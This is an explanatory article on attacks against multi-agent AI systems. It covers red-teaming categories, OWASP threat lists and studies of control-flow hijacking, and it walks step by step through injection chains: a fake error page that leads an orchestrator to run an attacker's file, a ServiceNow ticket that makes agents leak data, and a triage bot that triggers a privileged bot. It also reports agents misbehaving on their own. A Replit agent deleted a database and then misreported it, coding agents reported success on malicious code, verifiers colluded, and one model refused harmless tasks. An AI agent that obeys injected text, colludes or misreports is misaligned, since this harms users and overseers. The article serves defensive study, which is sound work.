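# Multi-agent exploitation: attacks on trust and coordination among AI agents

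## What is multi-agent exploitation?

Multi-agent exploitation is the abuse of the messages, trust and delegated authority that connect AI agents working together. An agent here is a language model that plans steps and acts through tools such as email, databases or code execution. In a multi-agent system, two or more agents exchange messages or share state to complete a task. Usually one agent or program, the orchestrator, divides the task, delegates the parts to other agents (its sub-agents) and combines their results. Delegating a part means handing it over with some authority to act on it.

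An accounts office might run on three agents. An email reader summarizes the invoices in the inbox but has no access to the bank. A payments agent can transfer money but has no access to the inbox. Each morning, an orchestrator collects the email reader's summary and instructs the payments agent to pay what the firm owes. Anyone can email the inbox, so an attacker can send an invoice containing an instruction meant for the email reader's model. If the model follows it, the attack is a prompt injection, which is text placed in what a model reads so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. If the email reader worked alone, the damage would be limited to what an email reader can do. In this office, the email reader passes a false summary to the orchestrator, which then orders the payments agent to send the money, even though the attacker never contacted the payments agent.

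*Agentic AI* (2025), a list of threats from the software security nonprofit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), traces such hijacking to the lack of separation between data and instructions in AI agents. The model receives both invoices and instructions as text. Two protocols standardize the connections that carry this text. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to its tools, such as the bank's payment interface, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to one another.

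### The Cloud Security Alliance's test category

The name comes from the *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (Huang, 2025), a manual that explains how security testers can red-team AI agents, or stage attacks on them to find their weaknesses. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, released the guide on May 28, 2025. Huang, the lead author, produced it with one of the Alliance's working groups and the OWASP AI Exchange. The guide has twelve categories of test, and the one in section 4.9, "Agent Orchestration and Multi-Agent Exploitation", has ten parts.

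Part 4.9.1 covers the communication channels between agents. Testers eavesdrop on the traffic to learn whether it is encrypted, inject malformed or malicious messages, and place themselves between two agents to alter their messages. They also check that agents verify each other's machine identities before exchanging data or commands. Part 4.9.3 covers the coordination protocols, which set the order and priority of tasks. Testers tamper with queues and timing by creating conflicting tasks and exploiting race conditions, in which the outcome depends on which of two steps finishes first. They then see whether the system recovers.

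Much of the rest deals with authority. To test trust (4.9.2), testers take over one agent and use its genuine credentials to give orders to the others. They then check whether the system detects the odd behavior and whether the other agents can revoke their trust. In the confused-deputy test (4.9.4), testers look for a privileged agent that uses its own legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it, as the payments agent did in the accounts office. To test role boundaries (4.9.6), they assign an agent work that exceeds its permissions, and Huang recommends repeating this test on several orchestration structures. To test for collusion and spoofing (4.9.8), they have one agent impersonate a trusted peer, or have two agents exchange falsified results. They can also plant inflated reputation scores for one agent in a shared channel and check whether other agents give that agent more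 weight.

Part 4.9.9 covers attacks in the opposite direction, from the sub-agents to the orchestrator. Testers first find out how the orchestrator uses the replies it receives, such as to update its memory or revise its plan. They then send replies with misleading information or embedded instructions. Two more parts cover the system as a whole. Testers check whether agents can fall into a feedback loop that repeats the same tasks until resources run out (4.9.5), and whether monitoring can recognize events at several agents as parts of one coordinated attack (4.9.7).

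Unlike the other parts, which describe tests, the tenth (4.9.10) proposes using AI agents as testers. The agents, trained on benign and malicious examples, would watch the target systems for known attack patterns and alert the security team. Huang lists the steps but gives no results from any system that has used this approach.

The guide covers how to find vulnerabilities but not how to fix them. It also does not rank risks, so a team that finds both an unencrypted channel and a confused deputy cannot use it to decide which to fix first. A separate OWASP project, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System, offers a method for scoring agentic risks.

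### The same attacks in OWASP's lists

OWASP covers multi-agent exploitation in several entries across two lists. Its threat list has seventeen entries, three of them grouped under multi-agent systems. Agent Communication Poisoning (T12) means manipulating the channels between agents to spread false information or influence decisions. Rogue Agents in Multi-Agent Systems (T13) are malicious or compromised agents that operate outside normal monitoring. Human Attacks on Multi-Agent Systems (T14) exploit delegation, trust and dependencies between tasks. In one T14 scenario, an attacker repeatedly escalates a request between two interdependent agents until the system grants elevated access on the assumption that an earlier step validated the request. A fourth entry, T16, covers flaws in protocols such as MCP and A2A, but OWASP groups it with the tool-based threats.

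OWASP (2025) published the second list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, on December 9, 2025. Four of its entries bear on multi-agent exploitation, and *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) briefly defines each. Identity and Privilege Abuse (ASI03) occurs when weak scoping and dynamic delegation let an agent use credentials or roles it should not have. Insecure Inter-Agent Communication (ASI07) is a lack of encryption, authentication or semantic validation in exchanges between agents. Cascading Failures (ASI08) occur when a single fault or malicious event spreads across linked agents. Rogue Agents (ASI10) are compromised or malicious agents that deviate from their intended goals, collude or hijack workflows.

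The table below pairs the entries whose definitions describe the same abuse.

| Abuse | CSA guide | OWASP threat list | OWASP Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged or altered messages | 4.9.1, 4.9.8 | T12, T16 | ASI07 |
| Misuse of delegation and privilege | 4.9.2, 4.9.4, 4.9.6 | T14 | ASI03 |
| A hostile agent inside the system | 4.9.2, 4.9.8 | T13 | ASI10 |
| Spread from agent to agent | 4.9.3, 4.9.5 | T12, T13 | ASI08 |

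The rows can overlap. For example, T13 includes an attack that involves both a rogue agent and a cascade, which OWASP calls an infectious backdoor. One compromised agent in a financial system embeds malicious logic in its reasoning, and the logic spreads as other agents consume its outputs.

ASI07 and ASI08 are easy to confuse, since a forged message can set off a cascade. ASI07 refers to a weakness, such as an unauthenticated channel, that exists even if no one attacks it, while ASI08 refers to an effect. Snyk's *Cascading Failures*, a training lesson from a security vendor, distinguishes ASI08 by how a defect spreads, not by where it starts. Sotiropoulos describes a detection agent that mistakes harmless network traffic for a coordinated attack. Downstream defense agents accept the alert as authoritative and shut down services or isolate networks. The outage is an ASI08 failure whether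 the alert came from an injection or from the model's own hallucination. Authenticating every message would not stop a hallucinated alert, because a genuine agent sent it.

In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) present the list as a response to real incidents and say the risks are not theoretical, but they attach a named incident to only six of the ten entries. Of the four entries that concern multi-agent exploitation, only ASI10 has one, and that incident involved a single coding agent and no attacker.

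### Gaps and later additions

Besides the two lists, OWASP has a guide to modeling threats in multi-agent systems. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) compares that guide with research on multi-agent security and proposes seventeen further classes of threat. According to the paper, the guide missed ten entirely and covered seven in part.

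Some of the missing classes describe attacks. In a "heterogeneous" exploit, an attacker splits a forbidden task among agents that each behave acceptably alone. For example, a well-guarded model writes the code and a jailbroken one supplies the unsafe phrasing, and monitoring either model would show nothing wrong. Other classes involve no attacker. A planner may override a verifier's objections and force a risky step, or a verifier may inherit permission to execute the tasks it was supposed to check. Harmful side effects of defenses also count as threats. A filter that sanitizes messages between agents can strip out context and so cause a wrong answer or a leak of sensitive data.

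The paper appeared in August 2025, and the lists OWASP issued that December narrow some of the gaps. ASI03 covers inherited roles and unintended delegated scopes, which is close to the verifier with too many permissions, and ASI10 mentions collusion. The definitions of the four multi-agent entries still do not mention the attack that splits a job among well-behaved agents.

Microsoft found one of the same problems in its own testing. In April 2025, its AI Red Team published a taxonomy of agent failures based largely on interviews and threat modeling. It already included agent compromise, impersonation and the manipulation of an agent's control flow (the order in which agents and tools run, and the decisions that set it). Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) adds seven failure modes after a year of attacks on deployed systems. One is inter-agent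 trust escalation, in which a compromised agent claims a false identity or permissions it does not have, and the orchestrator does not independently verify the claim. Microsoft compares this to the confused deputy problem in traditional software, except that natural language causes the confusion instead of system calls.

In the accounts office, for example, the email reader could add to its summary that the finance director has cleared it to approve payments. The attack works if the orchestrator accepts the email reader's claim about its own authority, even when nothing in the bank's software fails.

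Microsoft's announcement reports that bypasses of human approval were the weakness its testers exploited most consistently, and that injection through external content and poisoning of agents' memory were also frequent. It does not say how common inter-agent trust escalation was. The year of testing therefore supports including this failure mode, but does not show whether it is nearly as common as the others.

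### Attack, accident and unprompted collusion

Suppose the accounts office pays a large sum to a stranger. If someone wrote an email to trigger the payment, this is exploitation. The same loss can happen without an attacker if the email reader misreads an account number and the orchestrator and payments agent act on the error just as they would on a lie. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt describe a slower version, which they compare to the telephone game, in which each agent in a chain of delegation changes the task a little and the last one completes an action that no one asked for.

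The word "collusion" covers two situations. In part 4.9.8 of the CSA guide, the testers deploy the colluding agents themselves, as an attacker might. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt use "emergent collusion" for agents that start supporting each other unprompted. For example, a verifier might accept everything an executor produces because this keeps the task's success rate high. No outsider has compromised either agent, and both hold valid identities.

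OWASP's lists mix these cases. ASI10 covers both agents that have drifted and agents that an attacker has compromised, and its standard example is an accident in which Replit's coding agent deleted a production database and then produced misleading reports about it. OWASP's threat list puts the same incident under supply chain attacks, although it attributes the failure to a hallucination and poor separation between test and production environments. Anyone who counts entries or incidents in these lists to estimate how often attackers exploit multi-agent systems will therefore include some failures that involved no attack.

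Multi-agent exploitation, in the strict sense, requires an adversary who wants the outcome. Accidents are still worth studying, because if an error can spread from the agent that reads email to the one that controls the bank account, an attacker could use the same route. But accidents and attacks need different remedies. Verifying a sender's identity can stop an impostor but not an honest mistake, or two legitimate agents that approve each other's work.

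### What an automated tool can test

Section 4.9 asks for a great deal of work, and testers would like to automate it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), another joint project with the OWASP AI Exchange, examined how far one existing tool would serve. PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Toolkit, is an open-source framework from Microsoft. It sends adversarial prompts to a model, adapts them over several turns in response to the answers, and scores and logs the results. (Confusingly, PyRIT's "orchestrators" are the scripts that run an attack, and have nothing to do with the orchestrator of a multi-agent system.)

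The evaluators rated PyRIT's coverage of core red-teaming tasks at over 95%, its support for prompt-level agent testing at 80%, and its support for validating the behavior of a whole agent system at 40%. These ratings are broad judgments, not measured detection rates. The evaluators listed multi-agent coordination as "not supported" because PyRIT tests a single target at a time. PyRIT also does not track an agent's internal state and cannot observe whether an agent has actually called a tool.

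In the evaluation's tests of role escalation, for example, PyRIT tells a model that it has become an administrator, asks it for privileged information, and scores whether it refuses. The role exists only in the conversation, with no access control behind it. In the accounts office, such a test could give the orchestrator's model a poisoned summary and record the reply, which would cover some of part 4.9.9. It could not establish whether the payments agent would then have made the transfer, or whether the bank's controls would have blocked it. It also could not cover race conditions, forged identities on a live channel, or monitoring across several agents.

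Microsoft warns that testing the model alone will not reveal trust escalation between agents, and recommends testing complete task flows with multi-step attacks. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends that Microsoft's PyRIT add modules for testing multi-agent workflows and connectors to common orchestration frameworks. Until then, testers who want to know what a real system does under attack have to build their own links between PyRIT and either records from the agents' software or a simulated environment.

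## How do attackers abuse messages between agents, and what stops them?

An attacker can tamper with the messages between agents, or can get a genuine agent to send a harmful one. In the accounts office, an attacker could tamper by sending the orchestrator a false invoice summary in the email reader's name, or by changing the real summary in transit. In the second attack, the email reader writes the false summary itself because it has read a hostile invoice. The orchestrator may receive the same text either way, but signatures and encryption only help against tampering.

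### Forged, altered and replayed messages

Agents that use A2A find each other through descriptors, short files that list an agent's name and abilities. In an example from Sotiropoulos, an attacker clones a real agent's descriptor and uses it to register a fake peer. The other agents accept the fake and send it their coordination messages, so the attacker can intercept or change privileged instructions. An attacker with access to the channel can also alter a message in transit, or record a genuine message and replay it later. Replaying a payment order, for example, could cause the same invoice to be paid twice.

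Sotiropoulos recommends that agents sign their messages and authenticate each other. To sign a message, the sender uses a secret key to compute a short code from the text. The recipient checks the code with the sender's public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed the text or signed it with a different key. Encryption hides the text from eavesdroppers. A signature alone does not stop an attacker from replaying a recorded message, because the signature is still valid, so each message also needs a timestamp or a number that the recipient accepts only once. A fake peer can have a working key of its own, so the registry has to record which key belongs to which agent.

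*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) measured a signing delay of only three milliseconds per message. However, if the email reader summarizes a hostile invoice, its software signs and encrypts that summary like any other. The signature proves who sent the summary, but not whether it is true or whose instructions it contains.

### From a hostile page to a changed plan

In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (March 2025), Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov showed how hostile content can take over a whole system through its own agents. They call this control-flow hijacking. In their threat model, all the agents are benign, and the attacker controls only content that the system may read, such as a web page or an email attachment. The attacker cannot prompt the system directly, and the user is the victim.

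The attack exploits the difference between data and metadata. Data is the content that agents produce, such as the text of a page. Metadata includes the error messages and progress updates that the orchestrator uses to choose the next step. Both reach the orchestrator as text, so an attacker can write a page that looks like metadata. In outline, the attack runs as follows:

1. The user asks about a web page, and the orchestrator sends a browsing agent to read it.
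2. The browsing agent finds a fake error message, according to which the system must download and run a file to see the content.
3. The browsing agent reports this error to the orchestrator as the result of its task.
4. The orchestrator concludes that the task is unfinished and adds a step to its plan.
5. The orchestrator tells a code-executing agent to run the file, which gives the attacker control of the computer.

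The browsing agent reports what it read, the orchestrator reacts to an error, as it should, and the code-executing agent follows the orchestrator's order. An orchestrator that ignored errors would resist this attack but would also fail at many ordinary tasks.

The harm can outlast a single decision if the orchestrator keeps a record of its work. Magentic-One, an orchestrator in Microsoft's AutoGen framework, tracks progress on its task in a ledger, and a false report in such a ledger could affect every later step. Paul and Nandy tried three attacks on an orchestrator's coordination logic. They got the orchestrator to route tasks to the wrong agent in 32% of attempts, to corrupt the combined result in 28%, and to keep a compromised workflow running in 24%.

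### How often the hijack succeeds

Triedman and colleagues tested three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, with five orchestrators between them. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, all models from 2024. The researchers varied the user's request and the format of the fake error, and ran each variant ten times. Averaged over the models, a hostile web page led to malicious code running in 45% to 64% of attempts, depending on the orchestrator. These averages may be too low, since averaging the paper's per-model rates gives about 49% to 77%. Rates for individual pairings of orchestrator and model ranged from 2% for MetaGPT with Gemini 1.5 Flash to 100% for one AutoGen orchestrator with GPT-4o-mini.

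For comparison, the researchers tried three ordinary prompt injections from earlier research, which succeeded in 0% or 1% of attempts. The gap shows how much the disguise matters, though better-written injections might have narrowed it. Hijacking is still prompt injection in the broad sense, because the model obeys a fake error message.

Model refusals gave little protection. GPT-4o never carried out the malicious action when a user asked for it outright, but the hostile web page succeeded against GPT-4o in 58% to 90% of attempts. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote some, with a comment warning against running it, and the code-executing agent ran it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognized the code as malicious and put warnings in it, but reported success to the orchestrator, which ordered the code to be run.

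A sub-agent can also make an attack harder to spot by rewording it. In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) built a system in which an orchestrator directs a database agent and an email agent. They planted an instruction in a public table and waited for a user with access to private data to ask a harmless question. In successful attacks, the database agent fetched employees' social security numbers and the email agent sent them to the attacker. Access controls did not prevent the leak because the user was entitled to see the data.

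Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack when it powered all three agents, and often flagged the planted text as suspicious. When GPT-4.1-mini powered the sub-agents and Claude Sonnet 4 was the orchestrator, the attack succeeded about once in every 6 to 16 queries. GPT-4.1-mini had paraphrased the planted instruction in a way that hid its purpose, so the suspicious wording never reached the orchestrator. A firm could have the same problem if it uses an attack-resistant model as its orchestrator and a cheaper one to read email.

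More recent models resist known attacks much better. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) introduces MultiAgentDojo, which adapts AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, to systems with an orchestrator and two to four sub-agents. Across 949 attempts per model with no added defense, the attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025. The rates were 1.5% for Claude Fable 5 and 0% for GPT-5.5, both from 2026.

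Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the 0% attack rate doesn't prove immunity, since attackers could write stronger attacks than those in the benchmark. They cite a large public competition in which participants successfully attacked every frontier model tested. Claude Fable 5 also refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it recognized the setting as a security test. Such refusals may have kept its attack rate down.

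### Do models trust other agents more than users?

The most direct evidence comes from *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether 18 models from 2024 and 2025 would follow an instruction to install malware. Seventeen models carried out the instruction when it came from a user, fifteen when it came from a retrieved document, and all eighteen when it came from another agent. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 had resisted the instruction in the document, and Llama 4 had resisted it from both the document and the user.

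The counts make the models look more uniform than they were, because the researchers tried six prompts up to three times each and counted a model as vulnerable if any run succeeded. The peer test also changed more than the sender. The agent with access to the computer's terminal had the sole job of carrying out other agents' instructions, and it received the bare command without the manipulative text around it. Lupinacci and colleagues attribute the result to trust between agents, but the narrow role and the missing context could explain some of it.

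A smaller test in the same paper had the opposite result. The researchers replaced the terminal with a tool that could only check network connections, and tried GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three passed on a hidden command when it came from a user or a document, but not when it came from a peer agent, because the receiving agent extracted only the network address it needed. When the tool had options that could run other programs, the peer attack worked on all three again. Whether an attack works therefore depends on what the agent's tools can do as well as whom it trusts.

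Two other studies suggest that the weakness is partly social. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026), agents complied with unsafe requests more often when the requesting agent had higher status. An orchestrator has higher status than its sub-agents by design. *Under the Influence* (2026) tested six frontier models with a malicious adviser in three simulated environments. The models could judge the adviser's intentions accurately when asked, but they trusted it too readily.

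*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) presents TrustFork, the largest benchmark tested on 2026 models. An orchestrator works with four sub-agents, one of which has a risky goal. The researchers can change the identity each sub-agent displays without changing the model behind it. They collected 27,826 valid runs from 16 systems, with orchestrators including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3.

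Some labels show whether a sub-agent belongs to the same model family as the orchestrator. Falsifying these labels by swapping them nearly tripled how often the orchestrator obtained the risky sub-agent's response. Even when another sub-agent contradicted that response, the orchestrator acted on it in 72% of cases on average. In one of the software environments tested, the rate was 49% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 92% for Kimi K3. However, the risky sub-agent kept its authority after a contradiction in only 760 runs overall.

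Of the three defenses Mao and colleagues tried, hiding the identity labels from the orchestrator helped most consistently. Signed identities could stop an outsider from swapping labels, but an orchestrator could still give too much weight to a genuine label. TrustFork compares sub-agents with one another, not with users, so it does not show whether 2026 models still accept from a peer what they would refuse from a user.

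### Restricting which agent may call which

If the orchestrator's judgment is unreliable, developers can limit what it can order other agents to do. ControlValve, from the October 2025 paper *Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control-Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems*, restricts which agent may call which and attaches rules to the permitted calls. For a request to summarize a web page, the permitted calls might include the browsing agent but not the code-executing agent. The fake error message could still mislead the orchestrator, but ControlValve would block the call that runs the file.

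A list of permitted calls gives less protection against an attack that needs only an ordinary call. The orchestrator in the accounts office calls the payments agent every morning, so the list has to allow that call. Stopping a fraudulent transfer requires another rule, such as allowing payments only to suppliers already on the firm's list.

Paul and Nandy tested a looser version of the idea. They drew up a graph of the expected messages between agents, and a separate monitoring agent flagged unexpected recipients, unusual volumes and sequences that did not fit the task. Attacks that manipulate the orchestrator fell from 28% to 4.5%. The monitor runs alongside the system, so it adds no delay, but a fast action such as a payment could finish before anyone reacts to the alert. The researchers did not design attacks to stay within the expected graph, which an informed attacker would probably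 try first.

### Tracking data across agents

Peters-Gill and colleagues propose Multi-CaMeL, a defense that controls what can enter an agent's instructions. It extends CaMeL, an earlier single-agent defense that splits the work between two models. A planning model receives only the user's request and writes a program that sets which tools may run and in what order. A quarantined model reads untrusted content but cannot call tools. Hostile text can therefore change a value in the program, such as the wording of a summary, but cannot add a step.

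This protection can fail when CaMeL agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this failure boundary laundering and demonstrated it with three agents running on GPT-5.2. A user asked the agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack, and the researchers planted an instruction in the applicant database. The database agent and the orchestrator followed their plans, but the orchestrator's program then pasted the summary into its message to the notification agent, whose planning model treated the whole message as a trusted request. The notification agent sent the summary to the colleague and also emailed it to an outsider.

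They also prove that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, any system with at least two agents and one tool that returns untrusted data has some request for which that data can change the plan. This holds even if every agent is secure on its own.

Multi-CaMeL closes the gap by splitting each message between agents into an instruction, which the receiving agent's planning model can read, and data, which it cannot. The software tracks where every value came from and blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In the Slack example, the instruction would be to send the attached content to the named person, and the summary would travel separately as data.

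On MultiAgentDojo, the average attack success rate across five models was 12.9% with no defense, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0% with Multi-CaMeL. The attacks that succeeded despite CaMeL on each agent were all cases of boundary laundering. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 with no defense.

Multi-CaMeL also lowers performance on ordinary work. On AssetOpsBench, a separate benchmark of industrial tasks, its task success was 3.2 percentage points lower than that of individual CaMeL agents, which was already 21.6 points lower than that of an undefended system. The total drop is about 25 points, or about 14 for the two strongest models. Most failures occurred because the planning model must write its whole program before it receives any data, so it cannot add a step when a result requires one.

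The evaluation used the benchmark's existing attacks, and the paper reports none built specifically to defeat Multi-CaMeL. The case for the defense rests more on its design than on the 0% result. The design blocks hostile instructions however an attacker words them, provided the software tracks every dependency, but Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that the current version can miss some indirect ones. The guarantee also covers only systems in which each sub-agent has a single parent, not those in which agents message each other freely or share a memory.

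Multi-CaMeL also does not ensure that the data is true. If the email reader reports a false account number, that number can pass through the data channel to the payments agent, which then makes a planned payment to the wrong person. Blocking this requires a security policy on the payment tool, such as a ban on paying account numbers that come from email. Multi-CaMeL supports such policies, but the researchers tested it without any.

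### Layering several defenses

Paul and Nandy combined four defenses in a six-agent system that analyzes financial documents. The defenses were message signing, the monitor, filters that check each message for hidden instructions, and limits on the tools each agent can use. They tested 14 types of attack with 50 payloads each. For each type, they reported the highest success rate among GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded, grouped by where they enter the system.

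| Defense | User input | Tool outputs | Messages between agents | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Message signing | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Message filters | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tool limits | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Monitoring | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Paul and Nandy report that combining the defenses cut the attacks' overall success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. The 31.2% matches the average across the 14 attack types, but averaging the results for the combined defenses gives about 3.2%. The reduction is large either way, and the defenses added only 225 milliseconds to a 4.8-second workflow. The filters wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless content.

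The results for messages between agents are harder to explain, because signing nearly eliminated these attacks without examining content, while the filters that do examine content had no effect. The category includes hostile messages from compromised agents, which should carry valid signatures. The test may have injected many of the messages without a valid signature, which would make them forgeries. The provenance records attached to the signatures may also have helped stop the attacks. The paper does not test the two separately, so the 2.8% is weak evidence that signing stops a genuine agent from passing on hostile content.

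Paul and Nandy revised payloads that failed against the system prompts, the weakest defense, but tested the four added layers with a fixed set. They warn that adaptive attackers may do better, and cite a review in which such attackers succeeded more than 85% of the time against state-of-the-art defenses.

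## Why does a privileged agent carry out a request it should refuse?

When a company's payments agent orders a transfer, the bank's software checks that the order came from that agent, but not whether anyone entitled to order the payment asked for it. This is the confused deputy problem, which predates language models.

### Hardy's compiler

Norm Hardy, an operating-system designer, named the problem in 1988 in *The Confused Deputy*. His example comes from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users there could run a compiler, which translates source code into a form the computer can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler had permission to write to any file in a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held Tymshare's billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging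 output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

The operating system checked the requester's identity and allowed the change because the compiler had permission to write in that directory. A stricter identity check would have given the same result, because the compiler was genuine. The problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own permission, and had no way to specify which one to use for each file.

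Hardy considers several repairs and rejects them. The compiler cannot refuse to write to other directories, because users have good reasons to send output there. It cannot refuse to write to the protected directory either, since someone with legitimate access might want output in it. A list of forbidden files would need updating whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

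Hardy's solution is the capability, a reference that identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file. A user who wanted debugging output would supply a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. Users without access to the billing file would have no capability for it, so they could not make the compiler overwrite it. The compiler would not have to judge whether a user may write to a file, because the request would include the permission.

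### How a read-only request becomes a payment

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026), a review of 89 sources, applies Hardy's argument to agents. In its main example, which is hypothetical, a user authorizes an orchestrator to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one of the emails contains text requesting a payment. The orchestrator passes that request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user allowed only reading. The finance agent calls the payment tool with its own valid credential, and the payment service checks the credential and sends the money.

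In this example, the payment request comes from a prompt injection, but the payment succeeds because neither the finance agent nor the payment service received the read-only limit in the user's request to the orchestrator.

Agents make the problem harder than it was at Tymshare. A compiler behaves the same way each time, while a model's decision depends on its prompt and can vary between runs. The hostile request also arrives inside an email or a document, mixed with the material the agent is supposed to read.

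An attacker can get the same result by stealing the agent's credential. Many credentials are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. Someone who steals an agent's token for GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, can do whatever the token allows, and GitHub cannot tell the thief from the agent. The service makes the same mistake of treating possession of a credential as proof that the request is legitimate, although here the agent itself is not confused.

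### Attenuation

The rule of attenuation would have stopped the payment in the invoice example. Authority can only stay the same or shrink each time someone delegates it, so an agent may use only the permissions that appear both in the delegation it received and in its own set. In the notation of sets, this is an intersection:

usable authority = delegated authority ∩ authority the agent holds

The user grants {read}, and the finance agent holds {read, pay}. Since {read} ∩ {read, pay} = {read}, the finance agent may read invoices for this task but not pay them. If the user instead grants {read, pay} and the task goes to an email reader that holds only {read}, the email reader cannot pay.

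In a longer chain, each agent can pass on only the authority it can use itself. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, write this as cap₂ ⊆ cap₁, where the second agent's permissions must be a subset of the first's. A hijacked orchestrator could then withhold a permission from a sub-agent but could not grant one it lacks. It would still be the most dangerous agent for an attacker to hijack, because it has to receive every permission its sub-agents will need.

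Macaroons are tokens that put the rule into practice. Any holder can add restrictions to a macaroon, but no holder can remove them. Before handing one to the finance agent, the orchestrator could restrict the token so that it only allows reading a particular inbox for the next ten minutes. This only works if the software that receives the token can interpret the restrictions, and Surapani and colleagues note that agents and tools do not yet share a standard vocabulary for them.

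### ServiceNow: agents that enlist one another

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to manage support tickets and other records. In its Now Assist product, an agent that cannot finish a task alone can find and enlist other agents on its team. AppOmni, a security company, showed how an attacker could use this feature. A user with few privileges created a ticket and wrote in its description that any agent reading it should copy the text of a second ticket, which the user had no right to see, into the first. When an administrator had an agent process the first ticket, that agent enlisted another one that could edit records, and the confidential text appeared in the attacker's ticket.

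In other tests, AppOmni researcher Aaron Costello got agents to make a malicious user an administrator and to email data to an outsider. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout the testing.

By default, Now Assist agents run with the privileges of the person who started the interaction, in this case the administrator. Limiting the agents to that person's permissions would not have prevented the leak, because the administrator could read both tickets. Attenuation would have prevented it only if it had limited the agents to the privileges needed for the task, such as reading and categorizing one ticket.

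AppOmni describes no attack on a ServiceNow customer. ServiceNow said the behavior was intended and updated its documentation. Costello agreed, telling The Hacker News (2025) that it was "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". By default, agents deployed to the same channel join the same team and can discover one another. AppOmni recommends splitting agents into smaller teams and requiring a person to approve any step that changes records or sends email.

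### Google: one bot triggers another

The second case comes from the GitHub repository for Google's Agent Development Kit. Anyone could submit a code change to the repository, and a triage agent would read, label and comment on it. A more privileged agent started only when a trusted person posted a comment addressed to it. In *I'll Just Call You*, Lisichkin (2026) explains how an attacker could use the triage agent to start the more privileged one.

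The triage agent posted its comments from a user account with collaborator status, which counted as trusted. Lisichkin, a researcher at Pillar Security, wrote a submission that presented the triggering comment as a routine part of triage. The triage agent posted the comment, which started the privileged agent, and the privileged agent followed the instructions in it. The check on who had posted the comment worked correctly but did not stop the attack, just as identifying the compiler had not helped at Tymshare.

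From there, an attacker could have taken a GitHub token from the privileged agent's environment and used it to edit maintainers' comments and post approvals, making a malicious code change look as if it had passed review. The token did not allow adding code to the project, so a maintainer would still have had to accept the change.

Pillar Security calls this the first practical case of agent-to-agent exploitation in a real production system. The vulnerable agents were in production, but Lisichkin demonstrated the attack in a test copy. Other people had already tried injections against the repository's agents, and one succeeded, but Lisichkin reports no real attack that used the full chain.

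Google hardened the repository and credited the finding, but declined to pay a reward because the attack depended on deceiving a maintainer. Lisichkin then reported a similar attack chain in agents Google had just added. The second attack could have exposed the bot account's long-lived token and a key to a Google Cloud project. Google fixed it by July 21, 2026, and rated its impact as reduced because code goes through a further internal review before entering the codebase.

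### Trust between agents connected by MCP

In October 2026, the security specialist Syed Anas Mohiuddin showed how an injected instruction can pass from agent to agent as an ordinary work request (described in a Russian news report, Antipov, 2026, *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP*). The recipient may check the request less strictly because it comes from a trusted internal component. An MCP server at the end of the chain may hold credentials and give access to internal services.

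Mohiuddin calls this "protocol pivoting", because the attacker enters through one protocol and reaches abilities available only through another. *Protocol Pivoting*, a preprint from May 2026, outlines three versions. In one, an attacker who has gained access through MCP extends it because agents connected by A2A implicitly trust the component the attacker controls. According to the preprint, the designers of each protocol assumed it would operate alone.

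Antipov reports demonstrations, not attacks on real organizations. One flaw, in Google's MCP Toolbox, could have let an attacker redirect the server to internal addresses. Google rated its severity 8 out of 10 and fixed it in version 1.5.0. A second flaw, in an MCP server for exporting data from the security company Rapid7, scored 2.7, and Antipov mentions no response from Rapid7. Google's patch closes one route into a server but does not change how readily an agent accepts requests from its peers.

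### Short-lived credentials and orphaned sub-agents

A stolen token that expires in ten minutes is much less useful to a thief than the long-lived one in Google's repository. Developers can also bind a token to one agent's cryptographic identity, so that it fails when anyone else presents it. Both measures protect against theft, but neither stops a confused deputy, because it uses its own valid token right away.

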